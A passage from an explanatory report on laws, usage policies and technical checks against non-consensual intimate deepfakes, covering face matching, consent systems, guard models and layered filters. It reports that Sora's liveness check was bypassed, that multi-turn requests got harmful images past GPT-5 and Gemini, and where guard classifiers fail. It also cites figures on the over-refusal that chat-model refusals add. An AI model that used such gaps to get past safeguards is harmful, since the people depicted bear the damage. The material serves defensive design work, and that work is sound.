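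Publishing a forgery that depicts an adult is a crime only if that person did not consent to the publication and had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and the picture is not a matter of public concern. The publisher must also intend or cause harm. Separately, platforms must take down intimate images after a valid complaint, and Shultz and colleagues note that US and UK rules now give them 48 hours.

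A company that builds an image generator shouldn't copy these conditions, because it has to decide before anyone publishes the picture. The "indistinguishable" test is also risky as a rule for generation. A nude deepfake with a badly drawn hand or a large "AI-generated" label might fail the test but distress the person shown about as much. The EU's "realistic" is a better word, since Recital 12 requires only a credible depiction of the person.

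The version of the NO FAKES bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025 covers faces and voices in general, with or without nudity. It would give people a right over any "digital replica", meaning a highly realistic computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as their voice or visual likeness. The bill distinguishes between works in which the person never performed or appeared and works in which they did, but someone has materially altered the "fundamental character" of the performance or appearance.

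The part about alteration is a change rule, and it is much broader than the EU's. Brightening the colleague's party photo doesn't change its fundamental character, but moving the colleague into the dock of a courtroom does. None of the laws on intimate images covers the courtroom picture. But the broader rule is also vaguer, because "fundamental character" is much harder for a classifier to measure than exposed body parts. It is unclear, for example, whether the rule would cover making someone look thirty years older or removing a wedding ring. The bill also has exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody, and a picture alone often won't show whether one of them applies.

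### What the companies forbid

Usage policies are shorter than laws and usually vaguer, and companies revise them often. The wordings compared here date from December 2024 to July 2026, so a designer who borrows from them should check for newer versions.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid non-consensual intimate content. They also forbid using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity." The second rule is useful because it requires consent only when the result could mislead someone about what is real. Brightening a photo therefore doesn't require consent, but the courtroom picture does, unless it is so obviously a joke that nobody would believe it.

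Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 also bans facilitating non-consensual intimate imagery. It separately bans sexually explicit content made for pornography or sexual gratification, whether or not the person depicted exists. Google may allow exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. Its impersonation rule depends on purpose, since it forbids posing as a person without disclosure in order to deceive.

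Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 takes the simplest approach to sexual material by banning sexually explicit content in general, regardless of the person's identity or consent. Separate provisions cover privacy and deceptive impersonation.

xAI's January 2025 acceptable use policy forbids "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner." The word "pornographic" is the weak point, because many people wouldn't apply it to a picture of a colleague in a bikini, even though the picture uses her likeness and may humiliate her. X's January 2026 restriction on Grok dealt with revealing clothing directly.

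Meta's wording for Muse Image in July 2026 was "violent, sexual or defamatory" images of real people. "Sexual" covers more than "pornographic", but people could still disagree about whether it includes a plain nude or an underwear picture. "Defamatory" covers the courtroom picture in principle, though the word would be hard for a classifier to apply.

### Four requests under ten wordings

The table gives the most natural reading of each text. "Outside" means the wording doesn't forbid the picture, though another law or company rule might.

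| Wording | Beach photo | Undressing | Invented nude | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Outside | Forbidden for a system without adequate safeguards | Outside | Probably outside if accidental |
| UK creation offence | Probably outside | Forbidden | Outside | Outside, since no one intended to show her |
| UK generator ban | Outside | Forbidden to supply a tool for this | Probably outside | Probably outside |
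| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Outside | Making it is outside; publishing it can be a crime | Outside | Unclear if published |
| NO FAKES bill (2025 version) | Outside | Covered once public | Outside | Unclear once public |
| OpenAI | Outside | Forbidden | Not named | Unclear |
| Google | Outside | Forbidden | Forbidden if made for sexual gratification | Same as invented nude |
| Anthropic | Outside | Forbidden if sexually explicit | Forbidden if sexually explicit | Same as invented nude |
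| xAI | Outside | Forbidden if "pornographic" | Probably outside | Unclear |
| Meta (Muse Image) | Outside | Forbidden if "sexual" | Outside | Unclear |

None of the ten wordings is a pure input rule such as "do not edit photos of real people", so none stops the user from brightening the beach photo. This is some evidence against such a rule, though most of these texts address intimate images and were not meant to protect people from every unwanted edit. They offer little guidance to a designer who wants to prevent the use of a stranger's face on a birthday card.

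The wordings are fairly consistent in treating the undressing of a real adult in a picture as wrong, but they apply at different stages. The UK's creation offence applies as soon as someone makes the picture, and its generator ban can apply before anyone has made one. The US criminal offence applies only after publication. An AI company can act when the picture is being made, so the UK's creation offence is the closest model for its rule, even if the company operates in the United States.

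Most of the laws don't cover a nude image of an invented person, because there is no one whose consent is missing. Google and Anthropic may still forbid such images because they don't want their systems to make pornography. That is a legitimate choice, but its purpose is to restrict content rather than to protect a victim, so a company that makes it should write it as a separate rule. Otherwise its staff can't tell whether a picture was refused because it could harm someone or because the company would rather not produce it.

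### When an invented face resembles someone

The lookalike is the hardest of the four because every invented face resembles somebody. Suppose a face-matching program mistakes one stranger for another once in a million comparisons. Among eight billion people, an invented face would then match about 8,000 of them. A rule against nudes resembling any real person would forbid every realistic nude. To enforce it, a company would need a database of everyone's face, which would be a much worse invasion of privacy than the one the rule was meant to prevent.

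The UK creation offence avoids this problem by requiring intent. The EU text is less clear, because Recital 12 exempts accidental generation by deployers but doesn't directly address the company that supplied the system. The word "reproducible" probably helps the company, since users can't reproduce a resemblance that turns up once in a million pictures. But if a model gives the same famous actress's face to every third "beautiful woman", the resemblance isn't chance. The company could foresee it and should fix it, even though no user typed her name.

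### A wording to copy

A designer can combine the best parts of these texts into a short rule for adults:

> Refuse to make a realistic image that shows a real person in a sexual act, or shows their genitals, buttocks or breasts bare or covered only by underwear, if the supplied image did not already show that person this way. Allow it only if that person has agreed to this particular image. Treat a person as real if the user supplies a realistic picture of them, names them or otherwise makes clear whom they mean.

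The list of body parts and the line about underwear follow UK law, and they give a classifier more definite criteria than "sexual" or "pornographic". The consent clause and the comparison with the supplied image follow the EU regulation, except that the comparison here applies to each person separately, so it covers face swaps. If the user types a politician's name and supplies no image, the system refuses because no supplied image "already" shows the politician naked.

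Under this rule, the system brightens the beach photo but refuses to undress the person in it. It allows the invented nude unless the company has a separate rule against pornography. It also allows the lookalike, because the user didn't refer to a real person. If someone appears to be under 18, a stricter rule with no consent exception should apply instead.

Under the draft, the system will sometimes treat an invented person as real. For example, it will refuse to make a nude from an AI-generated portrait, although no real person needs protection. This mistake does little harm, because a user who wants a nude of an invented person can describe one instead of uploading a face. If the system mistook a real woman's photo for an invented face, it would produce the kind of picture the rule is meant to prevent.

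## Checking who is in the input and whether they agreed

The draft rule makes an exception for a person who has agreed to the image. To apply that exception to an uploaded photo, a system has to establish whether the photo shows a real person, who that person is, and whether they agreed. Each answer depends on the one before it, since an invented person has no consent to give and nobody can check the consent of someone they haven't identified. A system that answered each question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right only about 73% of the time.

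### Is this a real person?

The obvious tool is a detector of AI-made images, a classifier trained on real and generated pictures. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) used a commercial detector to study a 4chan board where people request sexual fakes. The detector often classified a photo as real when someone had replaced only the clothing, because the face and background were authentic. The researchers trained a second classifier for such edits, which found 2,363 fakes that the detector had missed, about 15% of all the fake images they identified.

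This mistake does no harm under an input rule, because an undressed photo of a real woman still shows a real woman. The detector's correct answers are a bigger problem, because a generated picture can show a colleague as easily as an invented face. The detector classified 13,539 sexual images as AI-made, and the researchers treated these as fakes of real people. An input rule that exempted AI-made pictures would have exempted all of them.

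*Content credentials* have the same limit. They are signed metadata attached to a file, recording which camera or program produced it and, often, how it was edited. The cryptographic signature lets software detect any later change to the file or the record. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, reports that cameras from Canon and Sony and Google's Pixel 10 phone support them. OpenAI attaches them to pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5 and adds SynthID, an invisible Google DeepMind watermark that is part of the picture itself. OpenAI concedes that there is "no single solution to provenance."

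Companies use "provenance" here to mean where a file came from. A valid camera credential is good evidence that the file is a photo, though someone could have photographed a screen. A valid credential from an AI tool is good evidence that the tool produced the file. Neither credential identifies the person shown or records whether that person agreed.

A missing credential is hardly enough to base a decision on, because it is very weak evidence of whether an upload is a real photo or AI-made. Many cameras never write credentials, and taking a screenshot can remove them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 uploads are real photos and 100 are AI-made, and that 5% of the photos and 40% of the AI-made pictures have credentials. Then 915 uploads have no credentials, and 855 of those are real photos. A missing credential therefore raises the chance that an upload is a real photo only from 90% to 93%.

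A designer can avoid much of this by treating every realistic picture of a person as real, as the draft rule does. That has little downside in a rule about sexual images. But with the same approach, a rule against all editing of real people would also block harmless pictures of invented people, like the generated grandfather and grandson.

### Who is it?

A company compares an upload with a list of protected people, because it can't compare it with everyone alive. A neural network turns each face into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that describes it. Training makes the embeddings similar for photos of the same person and dissimilar for photos of different people. Voice matching works the same way with recordings.

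The system then calculates a similarity score between the embedding of the uploaded face, *u*, and that of each face on the list, *v*. The score is often the cosine, (*u*·*v*)/(|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when the two embeddings are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but with only two per face, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system counts the pair as a match.

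Suppose the threshold produces one false match in every 10,000 comparisons between strangers, and the list contains 10,000 protected people. The system compares each face in a photo with all 10,000. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of no false match for someone who isn't on the list is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. So the system wrongly matches that person with somebody on the list about 63% of the time. For a photo of four friends who aren't on the list, the chance of at least one false match is about 98%.

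With *N* people on the list and a false-match rate of *p*, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Keeping that chance to 1% with a list of 10,000 would require a false-match rate of about one in a million. The company can get closer to that rate by raising the match threshold, but the system will then miss more protected people, especially in dark or old photos.

False matches aren't quite independent, because some faces resemble many others and a list might contain hundreds of actresses of about the same age. If false matches cluster on certain faces, fewer than 63% of innocent people will get at least one. But the average is still one false match per innocent face, so some people will get several, and the system may refuse their photos repeatedly.

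The length of the list therefore matters a lot. Cui and colleagues found 2,700 celebrities in the 4chan material, and the 50 most targeted accounted for 38% of the celebrity items. Celebrities made up 44% of all items, so a list of those 50 people would cover about 17% of the material, while a list of all 2,700 would cover 44%. At one false match per 10,000 comparisons, the short list would wrongly match 0.5% of faces of people not on it, and the long one 24%. A short list of the most targeted people therefore seems worthwhile, but a long one doesn't unless the matcher is much more accurate.

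Even a perfect list of celebrities would miss the other 56% of items, which showed people who were not famous. That share is approximate, because the program that separated celebrities from everyone else was right on 88 of 100 test images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* classified only 22.7% of the people targeted on X as private individuals. The two figures are not directly comparable, because that study counted content creators separately, while Cui and colleagues counted influencers as celebrities only if they had more than 10,000 followers. Users of the 4chan board can also request a fake of anyone whose photo they have, so the board probably attracts people who want fakes of someone they know.

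### Did that person agree?

The simplest consent check is a box the user ticks, like the declaration that Sora eventually accepted for photos of other people. Nothing immediately stops a user from lying, and the person in the photo may never find out. The box may still make a careless user stop and think, and it gives the company a clear reason to close a liar's account. Other companies could also follow Sora in setting stricter limits on the output when the evidence of consent is this weak.

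Live self-capture provides better evidence. Users record their own faces in real time, and the software runs a *liveness check*, which is meant to confirm that the camera is filming a living person who is present. Voice services can also ask for a spoken consent statement. Sora used self-capture for a feature first called cameos and later characters. According to Ostrovsky, Reality Defender said it got past the check within 24 hours, impersonating every executive and entertainer it tried. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built "a sophisticated deepfake system" and that it was strengthening its protections. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it benefits from alarming results. But its researchers worked from public footage, which suggests that self-capture is weakest for the public figures impersonators would most like to copy.

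Self-capture also covers only the user's own face. Sora extended it by letting people who had recorded their face give others permission to use it. They could keep their likeness to themselves, share it with friends, or open it to every user (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). They could revoke access at any time and delete any video they appeared in. OpenAI also showed them other users' unpublished drafts featuring them. A stricter setting, which OpenAI described in March 2026, limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations.

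This is the best of the consent checks because the permission comes from the person depicted. But it is only permission to use a tool, and someone who lets every user use their likeness hasn't agreed to any particular video. The person can see drafts and delete a video before it spreads, which partly makes up for this. For intimate images, though, a general permission would probably not meet the EU's requirement of explicit consent "for that generation or manipulation."

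Sora no longer offers any of this. OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026, and its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the developer version. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* reports that the company cited growing demand for computing power and said the research team would concentrate on robotics. Nothing in that explanation suggests that the permission system had failed.

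Sora's permission system did not work well for people who had died. OpenAI restricted videos of figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. and Mister Rogers only after family estates and an actors' union objected, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). In practice this was an *opt-out list*, under which the system may use a likeness until somebody complains. Muse Image likewise included public Instagram accounts by default. Opting out works tolerably for people whose estates or agents watch for abuse, but a private person may not know they need to opt out. Each person who opts out must also supply a name, face or voice for the system to recognise, and each new face adds to the false matches for everyone else.

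YouTube's *likeness detection* works after someone has posted a video. YouTube scans each new upload once for the faces of enrolled creators. These creators can review the matches and ask YouTube to remove a video, but YouTube bases its decision on the video's content. Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators* lists the questions YouTube considers: whether the video is realistic, whether it carries an AI label, and whether viewers can identify the person. Parody and satire can stay up.

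A false match also does less damage in YouTube's tool than in an image generator, where it blocks an innocent user's request. The creator can ignore an irrelevant video in a list, so YouTube can tolerate many more false matches. YouTube warns that the tool may also show creators genuine footage of themselves, because it searches for a face and can't reliably detect whether AI made the video.

YouTube has opened the tool in stages. It was available to well-known creators in October 2025, and Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reported a pilot for those groups in March 2026. In May 2026 YouTube extended it to all creators over 18, according to Biometric Update's *YouTube broadens biometric likeness protection against AI deepfakes*. It then recognised faces but not voices. Only people who own or manage a channel can set it up, so it does little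 for a colleague who has never posted a video.

### What the protection costs in privacy

To enrol, a creator has to give YouTube a government-issued ID and a short video of their face. YouTube stores the video, the creator's legal name and a template of their face for up to three years after they last sign in, unless they withdraw sooner. TechRadar reports that the ID requirement "hasn't gone down well with creators." Their reluctance is understandable, since they couldn't change their face the way they would change a password if the data leaked.

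The tool also harms people who never enrolled, though to a lesser degree. To find the enrolled creators, YouTube scans every face in new videos, including children's, and says it immediately discards scans that don't match. It denies performing facial recognition on everyone, because the tool can identify only people who signed up. That fairly describes what the tool does now, but it still has to measure strangers' faces to check for a match, and YouTube would only have to add other people to the list for the tool to recognise them.

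Celebrities give up little privacy by enrolling because their faces are already public, but private people give up more. Those who most need protection may have the best reasons to refuse. A woman hiding from a violent former partner, for example, might not want any company to hold her face, legal name and ID.

The alternative is to identify the users who make the images. Ostrovsky quotes the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding, who favours requiring users to sign in with verified identification so that the authorities can trace illegal behaviour. Heiding acknowledges that this would reduce anonymity. It seems fairer to victims, who would no longer have to hand over data to protect themselves, but it would require ID even from people who only want to brighten a photo.

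For some harms, a system doesn't need to identify anyone. It can refuse to undress the woman in a photo whoever she is, and check identity and consent only if someone claims she agreed. That would leave most private people out of any database.

### When the likeness is already in the model

Checks on uploads miss a picture of a politician whose face the model learned in training, because the user doesn't need to upload anything to get it. Companies can also filter training data, block names in requests, and run the face matcher on the finished picture. Checking the finished picture catches a famous face however the user asked for it, but the 63% problem then applies to invented faces.

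There is some evidence that such measures work when a company controls access to the model. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, it removed sexual images from the training data, blocked celebrity names and checked the results. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues say in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that they know of no evidence that anyone successfully used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual fakes of particular people. Stable Diffusion, which its developer released the same year for anyone to download, had a filter that users could switch off, and it became a common tool for making such fakes.

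Downloadable models also let users add a person the model never learned. The usual method, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. If *W* is one of the model's tables of numbers, LoRA trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, and uses *W* + *BA* instead. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The add-on takes little computing power to make and is easy to share, and anyone who downloads it can generate images of the person without supplying a photo.

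*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted models of real people on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. By the end of 2024, the site hosted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total. Some were trained on as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial advertised that training could take 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. The paper also examined about 2,000 models of real people more closely, drawn from Civitai and Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models, and found that 96% depicted women. One person tagged "Celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

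The count relies on tags that uploaders chose, and a download doesn't show what someone made with the model. Only 0.2% of the celebrity models were tagged "nude", though 14.5% were tagged "sexy", and uploaders had a reason to be discreet. But the total is probably about right, because *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) used a different label, Civitai's own "person of interest" flag, and found 33,804 add-ons in January 2025.

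Civitai's policy at the time prohibited showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context" on the site, but it did not clearly prohibit models of them. An uploader could therefore comply with this output rule by choosing modest example pictures, even if the model was good at producing nudes. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts require evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person. This would be an input rule that treats the model as the person's data.

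In May 2025 Civitai went further and banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the decision to new laws and pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a similar site, Tensor.Art, also restricted models of celebrities that summer.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, but users had already saved copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under generic names. That is about a tenth of the number deleted, so the ban probably made most of them harder to find, although nobody can count the copies on private computers. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 4chan users briefly shared more of these tools about two months after the ban. Some of the sharing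 may have moved there, but the timing alone is weak evidence. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the sexual models 4chan users still shared through an archive site had disappeared from their original host at least once. Since this sample contains only models that survived, it can't show how many deletions succeeded.

Hugging Face has acted less decisively. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that accounts it had identified earlier had lost some or all of their content, but that most of the accounts appeared to remain. In July 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* examined apps that run on the site and found that only 3% showed any sign of checking their outputs, although Hugging Face's policies prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery. The researchers also prompted the models behind the most prominent image-editing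 apps to make a woman in an AI-generated picture topless, and seven of nine did.

A host can't tell from the name what an uploaded model called "Test model" does, so it has to run the model and look at the results. In August 2026 AI Forensics built a prototype that does this automatically for apps on Hugging Face. It tests whether an app can produce non-consensual intimate imagery, which a host can learn without knowing whose face anyone will upload.

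## Building input checks, output checks and checks that compare the two

A host can test an uploaded model before anyone uses it, but a service that edits photos also has to judge each request as it arrives. It can check the typed request, the uploaded photo, the finished picture, or several of these together. The choice affects cost and speed, and limits which rules the service can apply.

### Checking the request

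The check that takes the least compute examines only the words the user typed, before the generator starts. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of how image filters treat different dialects of English, describes three ways to build one. The simplest is a small language model that scores the text for toxicity and flags it if the score is above 0.5. Latent Guard turns the request into an embedding, as face matchers do with photos, and flags the request if its embedding is close enough to that of a forbidden concept. OpenAI's Moderation API gives a separate score for each category of harm, so a company can set a stricter threshold for sexual content than for violence.

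A request check has no information about the photo. "Dress her in the outfit from the second picture" is fine if the second picture shows a raincoat and probably not if it shows lingerie, but the check gets the same text in both cases.

These checks can also miss harmful requests that need no photo. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on requests for nudity and violence, including many designed to get past filters. With each check set to wrongly flag 5% of harmless requests, a simple text classifier caught 25% of the unsafe ones, while Latent Guard and a third filter each caught roughly 40%. Companies now use much larger models for this job, so a new product's checks would probably catch more.

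The money saved by checking requests early can be small, even though it is the usual argument for doing so. Suppose generating and checking a picture costs 100 units, and the request check blocks 1% of requests. The check then saves an average of one unit per request, so it reduces total spending only if it costs less than one unit to run. A service that attracts a lot of abuse would save more. For most others, the better reason to check requests is to catch some violations that later checks miss.

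### Checking the uploaded photo

A check on an uploaded photo can run before the user types an instruction. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three such checks for the image generator it added to ChatGPT that year. The first compares every upload with known child sexual abuse material, using a tool from the child-safety organisation Thorn. OpenAI rejects confirmed matches, reports them to the US clearing house for such material, and bans the account. An input rule is clearly right here, because no edit could make the file acceptable. The second uses a classifier to look for abuse material that nobody has catalogued yet.

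The third check sorts uploads into three classes: no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. OpenAI tested it on almost 4,000 pictures. It recognised 97% of the 1,113 photorealistic children, but only 80% of its "child" labels were correct (its *precision* for that class). These figures imply that about 270 of the roughly 1,350 pictures it labelled "child" showed something else.

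Most of those 270 were adults. The classifier labelled 77.6% of the 919 adults correctly and failed to detect only about 1% of all photorealistic people, so it must have labelled about a fifth of the adults as children. At launch OpenAI did not allow any edits to photorealistic images of children, so a service with that rule and these error rates would refuse even to brighten those adults' photos.

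OpenAI had tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases "child". That seems right, since an adult who can't brighten a holiday photo loses very little compared with a child whose photo somebody sexualises. But the classifier could make more mistakes in real use. If 900 of every 1,000 people in uploaded photos were adults, the same error rates would produce about 97 correct "child" labels and 180 wrong ones. The true figure depends on how many adults look young, and OpenAI may have included an unusual number of young-looking adults in its test.

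OpenAI allowed edits to photos of adults but restricted what the result could show. The classifier's result therefore determined whether the input rule for children or the output rule for adults applied. The photo alone is enough to choose between them if the person's age is clear.

### Checking the result while it forms

A service that checks only the finished picture has to complete a full generation even when it blocks the result. Li and colleagues propose checking partway through. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it over dozens of steps. At each step, they compute one response using the user's request and another without it, then use the difference to steer the picture towards the request.

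The method records the difference *D* = *H* − *H*₀ at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, where *H* is the generator's internal response with the request and *H*₀ is its response without it. Averaging *D* across the picture gives a short list of numbers, which a simple classifier turns into a risk score. If the score is too high, the generator stops at step 15. Each classifier needed only 144 training examples of the forbidden content and 256 harmless ones.

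At the same 5% false-positive rate, this method caught 92% to 96% of the unsafe requests, depending on the generator. It also cut the waiting time by more than 60% for the requests it stopped. Legitimate users wait just as long as before, since their pictures still take all 50 steps. A consumer product would need a much lower false-positive rate, and the method would presumably catch fewer unsafe requests at that rate.

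*InGuard* (2026) combines several checks inside an image generator. It grades each request, adjusts risky ones, and examines a rough estimate of the final picture before the generator finishes. In tests on five openly available generators, between 97.9% and 98.8% of outcomes were safe, and it disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than a filter outside the generator did. InGuard needs access to the generator's internal numbers, so a company that rents someone else's generator can't add it itself.

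Both papers test images generated from text. Like any check that receives only the output, these methods can't apply a change rule to an edited photo.

### Why two separate checks can't apply a change rule

It might seem that a service could apply a change rule by running one classifier on the upload and another on the result, and blocking the request if either flags something. This doesn't work. Consider three edits under the draft rule for adults, which forbids exposing a person more than the supplied photo did:

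1. Brighten a photo of a clothed woman.
2. Brighten a photo of a topless woman.
3. Make the clothed woman topless.

The rule allows the first two edits and forbids the third. To allow the first, the input classifier must not flag the clothed photo. To allow the second, the output classifier must not flag the topless picture. But the third edit starts from the clothed photo and ends with a topless picture, so neither classifier flags it. Better classifiers wouldn't help, because the problem is how the service combines their results.

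The simplest solution is to run the same nudity classifier on the upload and the result, and block the request only if the result contains nudity and the upload doesn't. That handles all three edits. It fails for the face swap described earlier, which puts a colleague's face on an already naked body, so the check has to compare the two pictures person by person.

Nudity is relatively easy to compare because a classifier can score it. For changes such as adding a courtroom, the designer needs a model that takes both pictures, the instruction and the written policy, and judges what the edit added. Such a model is slower and more expensive to run than a small classifier. Yang and colleagues found that editing systems respond far more to the instruction than to the uploaded image, and they recommend checks that consider both together.

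A joint check can run before generation, using the upload and the instruction, or afterwards, using the result as well. Checking beforehand takes less compute, but checking afterwards can catch changes the user never asked for. For example, a user might ask for a summery background and get back a picture with the woman's headscarf removed.

Users can also spread a harmful edit over several turns. Lee and colleagues tested sequences of requests that look harmless individually but could together produce a harmful picture. GPT-5 produced harmful pictures in 31.3% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 in 53.9%. A joint check that compares each picture only with the previous one may find a small, acceptable change every time. Comparing each picture with the first upload would reveal the total change, but only while the service still has that upload.

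### Guard models

Most of the larger checks are *guard models*, which are language models that companies train to judge content instead of answering questions. *Llama Guard* (2023), from Meta, checked both the user's messages and the AI system's replies. It handled only text, but a 2024 version added pictures, and several newer guards also accept audio and video. A guard typically labels content "safe" or "unsafe" and names the kind of harm.

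In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to reason before it gives a verdict. They first fine-tuned it on examples that include the reasoning, then rewarded correct verdicts while discouraging unnecessary length. The training data contained 181,000 samples of text, images, video and audio. The guard comes in two sizes, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, both small enough to run beside a much larger generator.

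A designer has to check what each guard accepts, because current guards vary a lot. According to *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), Qwen3Guard handles only text, while Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety handles text and images. SingGuard can adapt to different policies, which is useful for a company that expects to revise its rules. GuardReasoner-Omni gives separate verdicts on the request and the response. These help locate where a problem arose, but they aren't a comparison of the two.

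A guard that accepts pictures may still use them poorly. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 guards and general models on almost 184,000 samples. Existing guards struggled when the harm was spread across text and pictures. Guards still flagged many samples after the researchers replaced the material with blank images, silent recordings or filler words, so that nothing harmful remained. Guards also flagged many harmless pictures paired with harmless instructions whose wording resembled known attacks.

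These results suggest that some guards rely heavily on superficial patterns. A designer can test for this by giving a guard the request "dress her in the outfit from the second picture" three times, with a picture of a raincoat, a picture of lingerie, and a blank picture. If the verdict is the same every time, the guard probably isn't using the picture. Wang and colleagues also found that large general models are good at moderation without special training, so a company that can accept the delay may not need a dedicated guard.

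### Two layers in ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI published unusually detailed figures for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026. Safety classifiers check each request before it reaches the image generator. A multimodal model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies then checks the text and any uploaded images, and later checks the finished image.

The recall figures quoted earlier for these layers come from the standard mode. OpenAI also ran the same prompts in a "thinking" mode, which reasons and can search the web before generating an image. In both modes, an automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus.

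In the standard mode, the prompt layer caught 529 pictures and the image layer caught 598, a total of 1,127. Only 658 of these were different pictures, so both layers caught the same 469. The image layer alone caught another 129, and the prompt layer alone caught 60. The same subtraction works for the thinking mode.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
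| Violating pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image layer alone | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt layer alone | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Expected misses if errors were independent | 20 | 56 |

The last row shows how much the layers' weaknesses overlap. In the standard mode, the image layer missed 12.7% of violating pictures and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If their errors were independent, 2.9% of the pictures (12.7% of 22.8%), or about 20, would get past both layers. In fact, 27 did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, which is weak evidence that some violations are hard for both layers. In the thinking mode, both layers missed 58 pictures, almost exactly the number expected if their errors were independent.

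Both layers therefore seem worth having. In the standard mode, 87 violating pictures would have reached users without the prompt layer, and 156 without the image layer. But each layer also adds false positives. If each wrongly blocked 1% of acceptable requests, together they would block between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for either layer, and a system that blocked every picture would have had perfect recall in this test.

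Recall can also be misleading when the generator changes. The combined recall was 96.1% in the standard mode and 87.5% in the thinking mode. The share of all generated pictures that were violating and uncaught was almost the same, at 0.9% and 0.8% respectively, because the thinking mode produced violating pictures only 6.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the standard mode. OpenAI says the thinking mode learned to turn harmful requests into safe pictures.

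The test counts only how often the prompt layer would have stopped a picture that turned out to violate the policy, so none of these figures measures how well an input rule about whose data the user supplied would work. OpenAI gives no separate recall for the check on uploaded pictures.

### Joint analysis in ChatGPT Images 2.5

With Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI added a joint check that analyses uploaded pictures and prompts together to find malicious edits. This check is the early kind, since it uses the instruction to predict the change. OpenAI kept the separate check on the finished picture.

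A new test used prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures. The system would have shown an unsafe picture for 1.09% of these prompts with the Sunburst version, 1.41% with the Flare version and 1.64% with Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant, overall or within any policy area.

For sexual content, the rate fell from 2.07% with Images 2.0 to 0.52% with Sunburst. All the percentages for that category fit a test with 193 prompts, so the number of pictures may have fallen only from four to one. OpenAI groups compromising depictions of real people with religious satire and several other things, and the rate for that category fell from 2.08% to 1.64%.

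Even a clear improvement would not have shown that the joint check works, because OpenAI changed the image generator at the same time. To isolate the check's effect, OpenAI would have to run the same edits with the check on and off. The best test cases would be edits where the photo and the instruction each look harmless on their own, since the older layers could not be expected to catch them.

The policy areas depend on the checks to very different degrees. Sunburst produced a safe picture for 90.4% of political prompts, and the checks blocked 9.2%. For sexual prompts, it produced a safe picture only 10.4% of the time, and the checks blocked 89.1%. A small drop in the checks' recall would therefore let through many more sexual pictures than political ones.

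### Adding the model's own refusals

Training the chat model to decline requests adds another layer, and OpenAI measured its effect in 2025. In the GPT-4o system, the chat model could refuse before calling the image generator. OpenAI scored the system on how often it avoided unsafe results and how often it avoided over-refusal, first with only the prompt and output checks and then with the chat model's refusals added.

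| Test | Avoided unsafe results | Avoided over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 |
| Attacks by human testers | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 |
| Prompts based on real use | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 |

On the automated attacks, the refusals improved safety by 0.6 percentage points and made over-refusal worse by 6.9 points. That is a poor trade unless the unsafe pictures would have been very harmful. On prompts based on real use, each score changed by only 0.3 points. Attack tests probably contain far more harmless requests that look suspicious than real use does, so they exaggerate how often an ordinary user would notice the extra refusals. The realistic test used only written prompts, so it doesn't show how the refusals affected requests with uploaded photos.

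### Training for a safe answer

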